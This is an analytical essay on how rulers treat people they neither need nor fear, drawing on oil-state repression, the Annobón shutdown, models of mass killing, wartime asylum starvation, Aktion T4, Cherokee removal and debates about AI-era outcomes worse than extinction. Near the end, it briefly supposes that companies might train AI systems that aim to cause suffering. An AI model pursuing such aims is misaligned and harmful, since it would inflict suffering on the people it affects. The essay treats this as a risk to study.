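A threatened ruler can respond without hurting anyone straight away. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) added revolutions to their earlier theory of how rulers reward their supporters. A ruler who fears a revolution can improve public services so that fewer people want one, or make it harder to organise by closing newspapers, banning meetings and cutting communications. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call the public goods he takes away "coordination goods". Vaccines are not among them, so the theory doesn't predict that a frightened oil ruler will close clinics.

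Restrictions on newspapers, phones and meetings also disrupt business, so a ruler who lives on taxes loses more income from them than one who lives on oil. Suppose a government shuts down the internet in a region that produces $1 billion a year, and output falls by 5%, or $50 million. A government that takes 30% of output in tax loses $15 million, while one that lives on oil and takes only 2% loses $1 million. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expect rulers with "free resources", such as oil or foreign aid, to choose restrictions, and rulers who live on taxes to choose better services.

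They tested this in a companion paper in 2009. When protest was growing, dictators with free resources cut coordination goods, while dictators without them did not. When protest wasn't growing, the effect of free resources was weaker and less certain. This is some of the best evidence that repression depends on the combination of fear and need. Oil made these freedoms easier to remove, but rulers were much more likely to remove them when growing protest gave them a reason to.

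In the 2010 article, dictators who depended on few supporters had roughly half the risk of losing power when they had extra non-tax income worth 10% of the economy. When protest grew, government tended to become broader if the ruler lacked such income and narrower if he had plenty. The level of killing and torture made no clear difference to how long leaders lasted, which adds to the doubts about whether cruelty works.

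Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had to use a very crude measure of how many supporters a ruler needs. They gave a country one point for each of four features it had, such as competitive parties or a government not run by the army, so they couldn't distinguish a ruler who needs a hundred people from one who needs ten thousand. But some history fits their account. Foreign lenders withdrew their support from Benin and Zambia during crises around 1990, and both countries moved to democracy. France kept supporting the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, which survived their crises without reform.

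### The protests of 2011

When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Gulf rulers mostly tried to prevent protests at home by spending money on their citizens. In February and March, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending, and Kuwait handed out cash to every citizen. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Benghazi, and he vowed to hunt down his opponents house by house.

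Libya earned almost as much from oil per person as Saudi Arabia did, so money alone can't explain the difference. Timing may explain some of it. King Abdullah offered money before any large protest had formed. Gaddafi offered each family 500 dinars (about $400) and gave some public workers big pay rises, but by then rebels held much of the east and his soldiers had already killed a great many people. Similarly, in the comparison of 88 dictatorships, oil led to extra spending only while unrest was limited.

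The Gulf rulers used repression as well as money. King Abdullah's plans included 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police, and his government banned demonstrations. The United Arab Emirates arrested five activists in April, after more than a hundred people had signed a petition for an elected parliament. This is close to what Xu found in China, where officials could arrest the few people they thought dangerous and try to satisfy the rest.

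In Bahrain, which has much less oil than its neighbours, the king gave every family 1,000 dinars, but large protests began anyway. Most of the protesters belonged to the country's Shia majority, while the royal family is Sunni, and a single payment was unlikely to settle their grievances. The king's forces cleared the protesters' camp, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support him.

Countries with little oil didn't all behave as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would predict. Morocco's king did offer a new constitution. But Syria had far less oil than Libya, and Bashar al-Assad still judged it worthwhile to shoot protesters. His government was at least as brutal as Libya's.

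Gaddafi still needed people willing to shoot protesters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith wrote in a newspaper article during the uprisings that a dictator's supporters will do this unpleasant work only if he rewards them well. In Tunisia and Egypt, the army would not save the president, and both presidents fell. Oil makes it easier to keep soldiers loyal, but some of Gaddafi's units still changed sides in the first week of Libya's uprising.

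### How neglect led to repression on Annobón

Annobón, an island of about 5,000 people, belongs to Equatorial Guinea but lies some 500 kilometres from its mainland. The islanders bring President Obiang hardly any revenue and couldn't overthrow him. For years his government mostly neglected them, as it neglected the health and schooling of most Equatorial Guineans. Activists told the Associated Press that the island lacked adequate schools and hospitals. A separatist leader complained, TerraDaily reported, that there was too little electricity, water and food, and that a ferry came only twice a month.

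The government had more use for the island itself, which extends its reach in the oil-rich Gulf of Guinea. A Moroccan company, Somagec, built an airport and a port there, and dynamited rock from open quarries. Residents said the explosions damaged their houses and polluted their farmland and water. Somagec says it did the necessary studies and that they confirmed the quarry was in the best place.

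In July 2024 a group of islanders on Annobón sent the government a letter of complaint. On 20 July the government cut off mobile phones and the internet across the island, according to Access Now's *Why Annobón's internet shutdown should matter to the world*. Security forces went house to house arresting people who had signed the letter, and eventually held 38 islanders. The charges included "abusive exercise of fundamental rights". A UN working group found the detention of 37 of them arbitrary, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Equatorial Guinea 2025*. Obiang pardoned those 37 in June 2025, along with 439 other prisoners, to mark his 83rd birthday. One signatory had by then spent 11 months in prison.

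The government's punishment made the island's existing neglect worse. International IDEA's *Fourteen-month internet shutdown isolates Annobón island and halts basic services* (2025) reported that the internet was still off that September, banks had closed, and the hospital could no longer handle emergencies. By then people could make phone calls, but many couldn't afford them, and they believed the government was listening.

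EG Justice's *Joint Statement on Allegations of Human Rights Violations in Annobón* (2026) describes reports that security forces used violence against islanders, including children, in early June 2026 and detained dozens. It also mentions alleged restrictions on traditional dress and community celebrations. The reports come from relatives and social media videos, and the government has published no verifiable figures. In September, Radio Macuto's *ASHO de Annobón cuestionada por su silencio ante los abusos* (2026) carried a complaint that the organisation ASHO had kept quiet about the abuse of young islanders. It is unclear whether the government has restored the internet.

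Obiang's government has not forgotten the island, though. In June 2026, as these reports were coming out, his son, the vice-president, chaired a meeting on preparations to open new infrastructure there, according to the Government of Equatorial Guinea's *S.E Nguema Obiang Mangue supervisa los avances finales de infraestructuras de Annobon* (2026). The infrastructure may improve islanders' lives, but it doesn't give them any say over where dynamite is used.

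The government may have seen a complaint about dynamite as a threat because a separatist movement had declared Annobón independent two years earlier, in July 2022. The islanders couldn't take the presidential palace, but a successful separatist movement could take the island and the sea around it. This danger was remote, but the government still thought it worth arresting dozens of people. It lost almost no tax revenue by cutting off the island.

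The government could also have easily afforded to be kind. It could have given every islander $1,000 a year for about $5 million a year, or negotiated over the quarry. It made arrests instead. A ruler who means only to neglect people may end up repressing them, because neglected people complain and he may treat their complaints as rebellion. Nahapetyan found that resource wealth is associated with more protest in general, and thinks this may be one way it leads to more repression.

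### Cheap cruelty without a threat

As in the research that Davenport reviewed, all these rulers had something to fear. DeMeritt and Young estimated the effect of oil in a country with a typical amount of unrest, and they explain it by assuming that rulers use violence to deal with threats. A ruler who faced no threats and took no pleasure in cruelty would have no reason to use violence, even if he would lose little by it.

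But this would protect subjects only if their ruler were very safe and knew it. Annobón suggests that even a remote danger can lead a ruler to repress his subjects when force is so easy to use.

Oil states are probably a better guide to the years when AI companies might fund the government but human soldiers and police still guard it.

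## When people who are only a cost are killed or left alone

In ordinary repression, a ruler needs only a few victims to frighten everyone else into obedience. Mass killing is often meant to reduce the population instead.

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) tried to work out when a government would want to carry out mass killing, treating it as a decision with gains and losses. They accept that hatred plays a large part, but they wanted to see how much calculation could explain.

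### Rents, work and rebellion

Their model has two groups, one of which rules. Each year the country's income is

R + b × N

where R is the rent from things like oil and diamonds, b is what each worker produces, and N is the number of people in both groups. The ruling group decides how to share this income and whether to kill or expel some of the others. The powerless group decides whether to accept its treatment or rebel. A war costs d, and the winner rules afterwards.

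The model also includes patience, q. If q is 0.95, people value a dollar next year at 95 cents today, and a dollar every year forever at $1/(1 − 0.95) = $20.

If nothing limits what the ruling group can do to the other, peace holds only if

R < (d − b × N)(1 − q) + q × b × Nj

where Nj is the number of people in the ruling group. Take a war that costs 50, two groups of 50 people, and q = 0.95. If each worker produces 1, the limit is

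(50 − 100) × 0.05 + 0.95 × 50 = 45

so the country can stay at peace with rents of up to 45 a year. If workers produce nothing, the limit falls to 50 × 0.05 = 2.5.

The condition makes more sense when rearranged:

R/(1 − q) + b × N < d + q × b × Nj/(1 − q)

The left side is the prize for winning a war, which is the rent forever plus the current year's output. The right side is the cost of the war plus the future work of the ruling group, which the rebels would lose if they won and wiped it out. Valuable work deters war because getting rid of the losers would throw away much of what the winners fought for. If people's work is worthless, the cost of the war is the only deterrent left.

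AI could make both numbers worse by raising rents and lowering the value of work. If rents rose to 2,000 a year and work became worthless, peace would hold only if a war cost more than 2,000/0.05 = 40,000, 800 times as much as in the example. This supports the earlier worry about the years in which people are useless to the ruler but can still fight him.

Valuable work protects people only if both sides care enough about the future. With two equal groups, q, which measures how much they care, has to be above two-thirds. Below that, higher output makes war more attractive, because this year's harvest is worth more to the winners than all the later harvests they would lose.

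### Why the winners would kill

In the first version of *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) gave a reason for a government to kill people it has already defeated. They assumed that the government has to give each group a minimum share of public money, and that this share is smaller for smaller groups. Killing members of a group therefore reduces what the government has to give it.

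Suppose two groups of 50 people, one of which rules, split rents of 100 a year in proportion to their numbers. The rulers get 50. If they kill half of the other group, they make up 50 of the remaining 75 people and get about 66.7, a gain of 16.7 a year. But they also lose whatever they were taking from the people they killed. If they took 30% of output and each victim produced 1 a year, they lose 25 × 0.3 = 7.5, less than the 16.7 they gain. If each victim produced 3, they lose 22.5, which is more than they gain.

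A government that is free to give a minority nothing has no need to make the minority smaller. But if foreign pressure forces it to share fairly, each member of the minority becomes an expense, and the government may prefer killing to sharing. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016), in *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, therefore advise outsiders to look at a country's economy and social divisions before they threaten to intervene or demand minimum standards for a defeated minority.

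A ruler who felt bound to pay every subject an income would have a similar reason to want fewer subjects, but he could strip some of them of citizenship, as Kuwait has done, rather than kill them.

### The record of mass killing

According to figures that Esteban and colleagues collected, between 12 and 25 million civilians have died in about fifty mass killings since the Second World War. Between 1960 and 2000, governments or rebels committed mass killings in about a third of civil wars (50 of 152) and in none of 23 wars between states. Esteban and colleagues think the difference arises because the losers of a civil war stay in the country and keep their claim on its income.

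Their example is Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing and expelling black African civilians in 2003. Estimates of the death toll ranged from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people fled. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, and its workers produced very little. Peace deals elsewhere in the country had also made elections more likely, which would have given large groups a stronger claim to a share of the oil revenue.

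For the published article, Esteban and colleagues used data from 1955 to 2007, when 28 countries had mass killings. Mass killings were more likely in countries with larger rents from oil, gas and diamonds, and less likely in countries with more productive workers. They also compared ethnic groups and found that small groups on resource-rich land were at greater risk of becoming victims.

These results fit the model well, but 28 countries is a small number, and oil is also associated with coups and bad government, which could lead to massacres in other ways. Some cases don't fit the model at all. The Khmer Rouge killed at least a fifth of Cambodia's people in the 1970s, even though there were hardly any rents to fight over and it relied on those same people to grow rice.

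The victims in the data also often belonged to a group that had rebelled or might rebel. In Darfur, for example, rebels had attacked an air base in April 2003 and destroyed several military aircraft. So the data are mainly about people who were both useless and threatening to their rulers.

### A group that cannot rebel

We can extend Esteban and colleagues' model to a group with no power to rebel, a case they did not study. If people can't fight and no outsider can make the ruler share with them, he already keeps all the rent, so killing them gains him nothing. If their work is worth something to him, he loses it by killing them. If it is worth nothing (b is zero), he loses nothing either, and in the model he has no reason to prefer killing them to leaving them alone.

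But people take up land, eat food and use energy, all of which the ruler might want for something else. The original model leaves this out. If we include it, the ruler's choice depends on whether he cares about people enough to give up the resources they use. The earlier condition for helping someone, w × B > c, still applies, but c is now the value of those resources to the ruler.

Suppose a family lives off a valley, and that living is worth $10,000 a year to them. Their ruler values a dollar of benefit to them as much as one cent for himself, so their living is worth $100 a year to him. He would leave them there if the valley could earn him only $60 a year as pasture, but he would take it if it could earn him $3,000 a year as a solar farm.

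If machines can house and feed the family somewhere else for $80 a year, the ruler moves them there and provides for them. If it would cost $500, he takes the valley and lets them go hungry. So a ruler with a little goodwill spares people if either their land is worth little to him or they are cheap to keep. A ruler with no goodwill leaves them alone only when clearing their land isn't worth the trouble.

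The extension leaves open whether a ruler would kill people or shut them out. Once he has their land, he gains little more by killing them, unless they keep trying to come back. It also assumes that he doesn't wish them harm. The best way to test the extension is to look at groups that nobody needed or feared.

### Hunger in the asylums, 1914–1918

Psychiatric patients in wartime came close to being a group that rulers neither needed nor feared. Some worked on hospital farms or in the laundry, but most cost more than they produced, and nobody expected them to revolt. Food was so scarce that feeding them left less for others.

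The psychiatrist Heinz Faulstich estimated that about 70,000 more patients died in German asylums during the First World War than would have died in peacetime, mostly from hunger and the diseases that came with it. The government did not order their deaths. Official rations were too small to live on for long. Most Germans survived by buying food illegally or getting it from relatives in the countryside, but patients locked in asylums could not.

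In 1920 Karl Bonhoeffer, one of Germany's leading psychiatrists, told his colleagues that they had watched their patients starve and had almost approved, thinking these deaths might help keep healthy people alive. The same year, a lawyer and a psychiatrist published a book that argued doctors should be allowed to kill people they called "unworthy of life" and estimated what such people cost to keep.

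*Historical aspects of ethics in psychiatry* describes how German psychiatrists around 1900 increasingly saw the sick as a danger to the state, the nation and the "race". So some influential people had begun to fear patients, even though the patients threatened nobody.

Hunger and hardship don't explain all such deaths, because patients also died in countries where food was less scarce. In English asylums, the yearly death rate rose from about 10% to 20% during the war. *Shackles and Chains* attributes relatively little of this rise to the influenza pandemic, and partly blames penny-pinching and managers who ignored years of official advice about controlling tuberculosis. In Le Mans, France, 350 patients died between June 1918 and June 1919, about 40% of those in the asylum, according to Dicopolhis' *Excess mortality in psychiatric hospitals*.

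### Hunger in the asylums of Vichy France

Psychiatric patients also died in large numbers in France after Germany defeated it in 1940. *Mission sur le drame que les personnes handicapées mentales ou malades psychiques* (Azéma, 2015), a report for the French government, counts 78,287 deaths in psychiatric hospitals between 1940 and 1945, at least 43,000 more than the peacetime level. The historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen, in Bailer and Wetzel's *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2019), puts the extra deaths at 45,000.

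The main cause was German looting. In 1942–43 the occupiers took nearly a quarter of France's meat and 17% of its bread grain, and kept French rations well below German ones. In the third quarter of 1942 a working adult's ration was 1,430 calories a day and an old person's was 1,240, when nutritionists thought people needed about 2,200 on average. At first the asylums got the same rations as ordinary hospitals. But asylum patients had often lost touch with their families and had no money for the black market, and the main state-backed charity didn't go into the asylums.

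A patient whom someone cared about had a much better chance of surviving. The writer Antonin Artaud was wasting away in an asylum near Paris until his friend Robert Desnos, a poet, persuaded a doctor in the southern town of Rodez to take him. The doctor bought food on the black market, and Artaud soon put on 13 kilos. The painter Séraphine Louis had nobody to help her. She died in August 1942 in the asylum at Clermont-de-l'Oise, where more than 3,000 others also died during the war, and was buried in a common grave.

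When asylum doctors asked for extra food in March 1942, the health minister, Serge Huard, told them that this was reserved for the active part of the population, "children and workers". That is what one would expect from a government that feeds people because it needs them. But on 4 December 1942 the government gave all psychiatric patients supplements worth about 225 calories a day, with more for the weakest quarter. At the Maison-Blanche hospital, the death rate fell from 29.4% in 1942 to 18% in 1943.

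The extra food cost very little. France had roughly 100,000 psychiatric patients and 40 million people, so the basic supplement took

225 × 100,000 / 40 million ≈ 0.6 calories a day

from the average person. The government could have afforded this two years earlier. It had many other hungry people to think of, but even so its goodwill towards these patients must have been very weak.

Historians disagree about why the government acted. Von Bueltzingsloewen credits asylum doctors, who began campaigning in late 1941 and raised the matter at a congress in Montpellier in October 1942. Azéma says the reasons are unknown, but wonders whether the minister who signed the order, Max Bonnafous, listened to his wife, a hospital doctor whose father had worked in asylums. In either case, the pressure came from people who had no power to threaten the government. The country had only 207 psychiatrists, and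 other doctors had little respect for them.

About 50,000 more people than usual died in homes for the old and infirm, which received smaller supplements. The residents were just as helpless as the psychiatric patients.

From the 1980s, some French writers claimed that the Vichy government had deliberately exterminated its psychiatric patients. Von Bueltzingsloewen found no evidence of such a plan, and Azéma agrees with her. On Marcus's scale, the government was guilty of indifference and perhaps, by 1942, of recklessness.

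### Aktion T4

Germany did plan to kill asylum patients. In a note dated 1 September 1939, the day the war began, Hitler authorised doctors to grant a "merciful death" to the incurably ill. Officials ran the programme from Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, which is why historians call it Aktion T4. They sent questionnaires to the asylums, and doctors who had never met the patients decided from the answers who should die. Buses took those selected to one of six killing centres, where staff murdered them with carbon monoxide.

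By August 1941 they had killed about 70,000 people. Azéma estimates at least 200,000 deaths, and more probably 250,000, across the various programmes, including later killings by drugs and starvation.

Bailer and Wetzel describe the motives as racist and economic, and there is good evidence for both. The questionnaires recorded what work each patient did, and those who worked well were more likely to be spared. After the war, American investigators at the Hartheim killing centre in Austria found a document with a calculation that murdering 70,273 patients would save 885 million marks over ten years, or about 1,260 marks per person per year.

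But altogether it came to less than 0.1% of what Germany produced, and the killers went to a lot of trouble for it. They converted buildings, invented causes of death and wrote letters of condolence to families. They also murdered Jewish patients as a group, whatever work they could do. At the asylum in Kaufbeuren, Bavaria, staff killed a four-year-old boy on 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered, when nobody can have thought his food was needed for the war.

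The comparison with France is the clearest sign that cost alone doesn't explain T4. Food was much scarcer in France, so keeping a patient alive there took more from everyone else, yet Germany was the country that built gas chambers. On 30 November 1942, the Bavarian interior ministry told asylums to give better food to patients who worked or could still recover, at the expense of the others. Four days later, the Vichy government gave extra food to all asylum patients. In Germany, a belief that these lives had no value, or were a danger to the race, had turned weak goodwill into hostility.

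### What protest changed

T4 was supposed to be secret, but families noticed when several patients from one asylum died within days of each other. On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He asked what would happen to his listeners when they grew old and unproductive, and to soldiers who came home disabled. Three weeks later Hitler ordered the gassing to stop.

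Galen's argument was the one most likely to worry Hitler, because it linked people the government didn't need to people it did. Germany had just invaded the Soviet Union and could hardly risk having its soldiers wonder what would happen to them if they lost a leg. Some Nazi leaders wanted to hang Galen, but others feared losing the support of Catholics in his region during the war.

The protest achieved less than it seemed to. The organisers had already killed about as many people as they originally planned to, so historians argue about how much the sermon mattered. Doctors went on killing patients in ordinary asylums with overdoses and starvation diets, and more people died after the halt than before it. Many of the T4 staff moved to occupied Poland, where they ran the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

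A ruler who needed no soldiers could have ignored Galen. The French doctors are a more hopeful example for people under such a ruler. They had nothing to bargain with and still got more food for their patients, though the government they were asking didn't want the patients dead.

### The Cherokee

Asylum patients competed with other people for food, but the competition has more often been for land. Esteban and colleagues meant their model to cover expulsion as well as killing, and the first version of their paper opens with Thomas Jefferson's threat to fight any hostile tribe until it was "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi".

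By the 1830s the Cherokee, who lived mainly in Georgia and the neighbouring states, were hardly hostile. Several hundred had fought alongside Andrew Jackson in 1814. They had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. But white Georgians wanted their land to grow cotton and, after gold was found there in the late 1820s, to mine.

Planters already had enslaved black people to do the work, so they had no need of the Cherokee and got rid of them. While the army was marching the Cherokee out of the South-East, slave traders were marching hundreds of thousands of people into it. The planters needed the enslaved people but still treated them brutally.

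In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia kept enforcing them and Jackson, by then president, did nothing to stop it. The government then signed a treaty with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority to give up the land. Many white Americans objected, and the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the remaining 16,000 Cherokee and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.

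The government had promised the Cherokee $5 million and land in the west, like the ruler who moves the family out of the valley because he can keep them cheaply somewhere else. Congress cared enough about them to pay something for their removal, but not enough to let them stay or to make sure they survived the journey.

About a thousand Cherokee stayed behind in the mountains of North Carolina, where their descendants still live. Some had a separate legal status, and a white merchant whom a local chief had adopted bought land on their behalf. It also helped that few settlers wanted steep, wooded land that was no good for cotton.

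The Cherokee who went west were safe only while settlers had little interest in Oklahoma. Around 1900 Congress broke up the tribes' shared land into private plots, and most of it soon passed to white owners. The American economy had grown more than tenfold since 1838, so the country could have afforded to leave the Cherokee alone far more easily, but more people now wanted the land.

### Neighbours in the Andaman Islands

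The coastline of North Sentinel Island has done much to protect the Sentinelese, who live there by themselves. In 1858 the British built a prison colony at Port Blair, about 50 kilometres away, because it had an excellent harbour. Several thousand Great Andamanese lived around it and on the islands to the north. A century later about twenty were left. Most had died of diseases the colony brought, such as measles and syphilis, rather than from deliberate killing by the British. North Sentinel has coral reefs and no harbour, so nobody built anything there.

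In 1880 a British officer took six Sentinelese to Port Blair. Two adults soon fell ill and died, and he sent the four children back with presents. From the 1960s Indian officials visited by boat with coconuts, but the government gave up regular visits in the 1990s, partly because an ordinary infection could kill everyone on the island. India now spends a little money protecting the Sentinelese, with patrols that keep strangers away, rather than just ignoring them.

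Great Nicobar, further south in the same Indian territory, is a harder test because it is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. In 2022 India approved a plan for a port, an airport, a power station and a new town there. A few hundred Shompen live on the island, and most of them avoid outsiders. The government says it won't displace them, but in 2024, 39 scholars who study genocide warned that the project would be a death sentence for the Shompen, chiefly because of disease. Similar laws are meant to protect both tribes, yet the government seems willing to take a much greater risk with the Shompen than with the Sentinelese.

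### Whether abundance would end the competition

A society can get much richer and want more land than before, as happened in Oklahoma. So a very rich ruler might still want other people's fields, even if he could make food in factories and collect energy in space.

AI currently takes up very little land. The buildings that house data centres are small, and the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Companies that want land usually have to buy it. In northern Virginia they have paid more than a million dollars an acre, so landowners have profited greatly. Tenants gain much less, and so would owners if the courts stopped protecting them.

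Fast growth would change this quickly. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Solar panels collect about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so covering all of the Earth's land with them would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times what people use now. Energy use would reach that level in about 190 years if it grew by 3% a year, or in about 22 years if it grew by 30% a year.

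Reactors could replace some of the panels, but all the energy they produce ends up as heat. At a hundred times today's energy use, that heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A ruler who used that much energy could therefore ruin people's land without entering it.

Energy use may well grow more slowly than the economy, as it has in most rich countries. AI could also make computers far more efficient, though people might then use more of them. These figures are therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast, but they show that an economy could be enormously rich and still short of land.

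People, on the other hand, could live on very little of it. Suppose each person had 5,000 watts, which is more than the average European uses now and would include enough to make their food in factories. That would take

5,000 / 40 = 125 square metres of panels each

For 8.3 billion people, this comes to about a million square kilometres, roughly the size of Egypt, or 0.7% of the Earth's land. A ruler with even slight goodwill might give up that much. But most people would have to leave their farms, depend on machines that he controls, and trust a promise like the one Congress made to the Cherokee.

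The pressure would ease if industry moved into space, since the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as people now use. The most dangerous time would then be the few decades when the economy was growing very fast but was still confined to Earth. But even in space, an economy growing at 30% a year would need all of the Sun's energy in less than 120 years.

Whether the competition ends therefore depends on whether the ruler's wants have a limit. A ruler who wants palaces, long life and good company could have them and leave most of the Earth alone. One who wants as many computers as possible, or who fears falling behind a rival, would always have a use for more land.

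AI may also change which people are protected by living on land that rulers don't want. The Cherokee who stayed in North Carolina were safer because cotton wouldn't grow there, and desert herders have often been left in peace for much the same reason. But the central Sahara gets more than twice as much sunlight as Germany, so a ruler who wanted energy instead of crops might take land there first.

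## Which outcomes would be worse than extinction

Desert herders who lost their land to solar panels might starve, or they might move to a shanty town and survive. Either would be terrible for them, but neither is obviously worse than human extinction. One test is whether the people living through an outcome would have reason to prefer death. Another is whether the whole future would hold more bad than good. People disagree about such comparisons more than one might expect. In Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016), which presents a poll of readers on suffering and oblivion, Scott Alexander writes that other people often turn out not to share moral preferences he had thought self-evident.

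### Abandonment

Most people who lost everything they live on would die quite soon. The ten Irish prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 lived for between 46 and 73 days without food, and people with a little food last longer. If everyone alive today starved to death over three months, they would go through

8.3 billion × 0.25 years ≈ 2.1 billion years

of starvation between them. No famine in history comes close to this. But extinction would also kill everyone, perhaps just as painfully. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats the deaths in an extinction as billions of personal disasters, and adds that they would at least leave nobody behind to mourn. Abandonment would leave some mourners, so it could involve slightly more grief.

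Some people would survive on land the ruler didn't want, and most of them would probably still prefer to live. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, people boiled leather belts and ate carpenter's glue to stay alive. But they could hope that the siege would end, which abandoned people might not be able to do, so people who have been very poor for most of their lives may be a better comparison. Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 slum dwellers, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta for *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001). On average they rated their lives as slightly worse than neutral, which is bad by most standards but far from wanting to die, and they were fairly satisfied with their families and friends.

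If a ruler abandoned his subjects, the future would probably still hold more good than bad, because he and his friends would live on and might live very well. Abandonment could be worse than extinction only if large numbers of people went on for generations with lives that weren't worth living. But neglect tends to limit the misery it causes, because people who can barely feed themselves die early and don't become numerous.

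### Being ignored or provided for

People who keep their land and get no help would live roughly as most people did before 1800, when nearly half of all children died before they grew up. That is a hard life, but few people who lived it seem to have wished that humanity would end. Some people even prefer to be left alone. When a volcano erupted on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic, in 1961, the British government moved its 260 or so inhabitants to England. They had jobs and free health care there, and the following year they voted by 148 to 5 to go home. (Ships did bring them supplies, so nobody was ignoring them completely.)

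Hardly anyone the ruler provided for would have reason to prefer death. Some would find it humiliating to live on a tyrant's generosity, and a few might rather die than accept it, but even they would be well fed and free to hold that view. By the first standard, then, both outcomes are much better than extinction.

By the second standard, whether an outcome is worse than extinction depends on who else exists. A ruler could keep ten billion citizens in comfort through an economy that depends on the suffering of some other kind of being. The citizens might not know or care about that suffering, but it could make the future as a whole worse than an empty world.

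### Torment and the number of victims

Many victims of torment would prefer to die. Crews on Atlantic slave ships hung nets along the sides to stop captives from jumping overboard, and force-fed those who refused to eat, because a dead captive brought in no money. A ruler who wanted people to suffer would have a similar reason to keep them alive, and could use much better medicine to do so.

Torment would therefore be worse than extinction for its victims, but whether it made the whole future worse would depend on how many victims there were. Suppose a ruler used advanced medicine to keep 10,000 enemies in agony for a million years. Their suffering would total 10 billion years, nearly five times as long as that of everyone in the starvation example. But if ten billion other people lived well meanwhile, there would be a million years of good life for every year of agony. The future would be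 worse than an empty world only if a year of agony were more than a million times as bad as a year of good life is good.

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka used this kind of reasoning to argue that even a vengeful ruler would probably be better than extinction. A ruler with thousands of enemies could torture them all on Earth forever and still leave the rest of the universe for people he likes. Habryka thinks that almost everyone, including Putin, has people they love and would want a world full of happy human beings. For cruelty to outweigh that happiness, the ruler would have to create new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of an enemy. Habryka thinks this would take some unusual philosophical beliefs as well as hatred.

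Knutsson worries far more about suffering than Habryka does, but he agrees that the possibility of creating new victims is important. If the number of lives is fixed, only so many can be horrible, so he regards the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor.

### Whether the ruler would create much good

One commenter on Habryka's essay doubted that a selfish ruler would fill the universe with happy people. Such a ruler might store most of the resources he could reach to prolong his own life, and keep only a small society around him whose members lived and died at his whim. That society would contain about as much terror as happiness, so the future could be worse than extinction even without trillions of victims.

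Habryka replied that nearly everybody wants children and wants those children to have children, which would fill the universe in time. This is uncertain, because about two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population. Habryka could still be right over thousands of years, since a few groups, such as the Amish in North America, double in number roughly every 20 years. But the ruler would have to let them spread, and a ruler who was hoarding resources for himself would have good reason to stop them.

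This is probably the best of the replies to Habryka, because it holds even if the ruler is just an ordinary egoist with a bad temper.

### Hatred and ideology without a limit

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought Habryka had made hatred sound too rational. He argued that someone obsessed with Bob could torture him as badly as possible and still be furious that he wasn't suffering more. Making copies of Bob would be the only way left to hurt him further, and no number of copies would be enough. Habryka replied that this sounded like a compulsion people would want to be rid of once they thought about it. Sotala agreed that some would, but said others would realise that Bob would suffer less if they let go of their hatred, and would protect it for that reason.

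Another commenter thought that people who love cruelty would find depth and variety in it, as other people do in art, and so would want more of it as they grew richer. Habryka conceded that his argument doesn't hold for such people. He thought they were extremely rare, even among dictators, and put the chance that Putin is one at about 3%.

An ideology could also produce victims without limit if it condemns a proportion of people instead of particular enemies. As the earlier survey found, more than a tenth of people in every country studied wanted to create a hell for at least 1% of humanity. Suppose a ruler did this to 1% of each generation, while the population stayed constant and everyone else lived for 80 years. Each year, 1/80 of the population would be born, and 1% of those people would eventually go to hell. The number in hell would therefore grow by

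0.01 × 1/80 = 1/8,000

of the living population a year. After 8,000 years, there would be as many people in hell as on Earth, and after 80,000 years there would be ten times as many. The ruler would never have to copy anybody or raise the proportion he condemned. He would only have to keep his prisoners alive and never let them out.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin describes a scenario called "Hell on Earth", in which AI makes propaganda so effective that an ideology glorifying suffering spreads and becomes permanent. He rates lasting worldwide totalitarianism in general as fairly severe but not very plausible, though he says such ratings rest on first impressions.

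### What would have to come together

Jim Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* sets out the conditions for sadism to have so much influence. Buhler defines sadism as wanting more suffering for its own sake, even if the sadist takes no pleasure in it or wants it only for people who supposedly deserve it. This would include a judge who sent people to a hell out of duty and without pleasure.

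Some people may be born or brought up as sadists, ideas that encourage cruelty may spread, and companies may accidentally train AI systems that aim to cause suffering. To bring about an outcome worse than extinction, such people or systems would also have to gain decisive influence. That depends on whether they see a reason to seek it and a way to get it, and on how well other people's precautions work.

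Buhler thinks it very unlikely by default that anyone would ever sadistically cause suffering on an astronomical scale. He gives no figure, and when he published the essay he warned that he had written it in 2024 and might have changed his mind since. His estimate also covers the whole chain of events, including whether anyone gains absolute power. Once a ruler has it, the second condition is met and the danger depends mostly on the ruler's character. Habryka's point about numbers is still somewhat reassuring, since a sadist might be content with a few victims.

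Buhler thinks efforts to keep sadists out of power could backfire. Publicity might make cruel ideas more popular. Sadists might also be more likely than others to wreck civilisation, in which case stopping them would leave more people alive to fight and suffer later. The first concern seems reasonable, though nobody has tested it. The second is hard to take seriously as a reason to tolerate a sadistic ruler, because he would cause suffering much more directly than the conflicts that might follow without him.

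### Suffering that nobody wants

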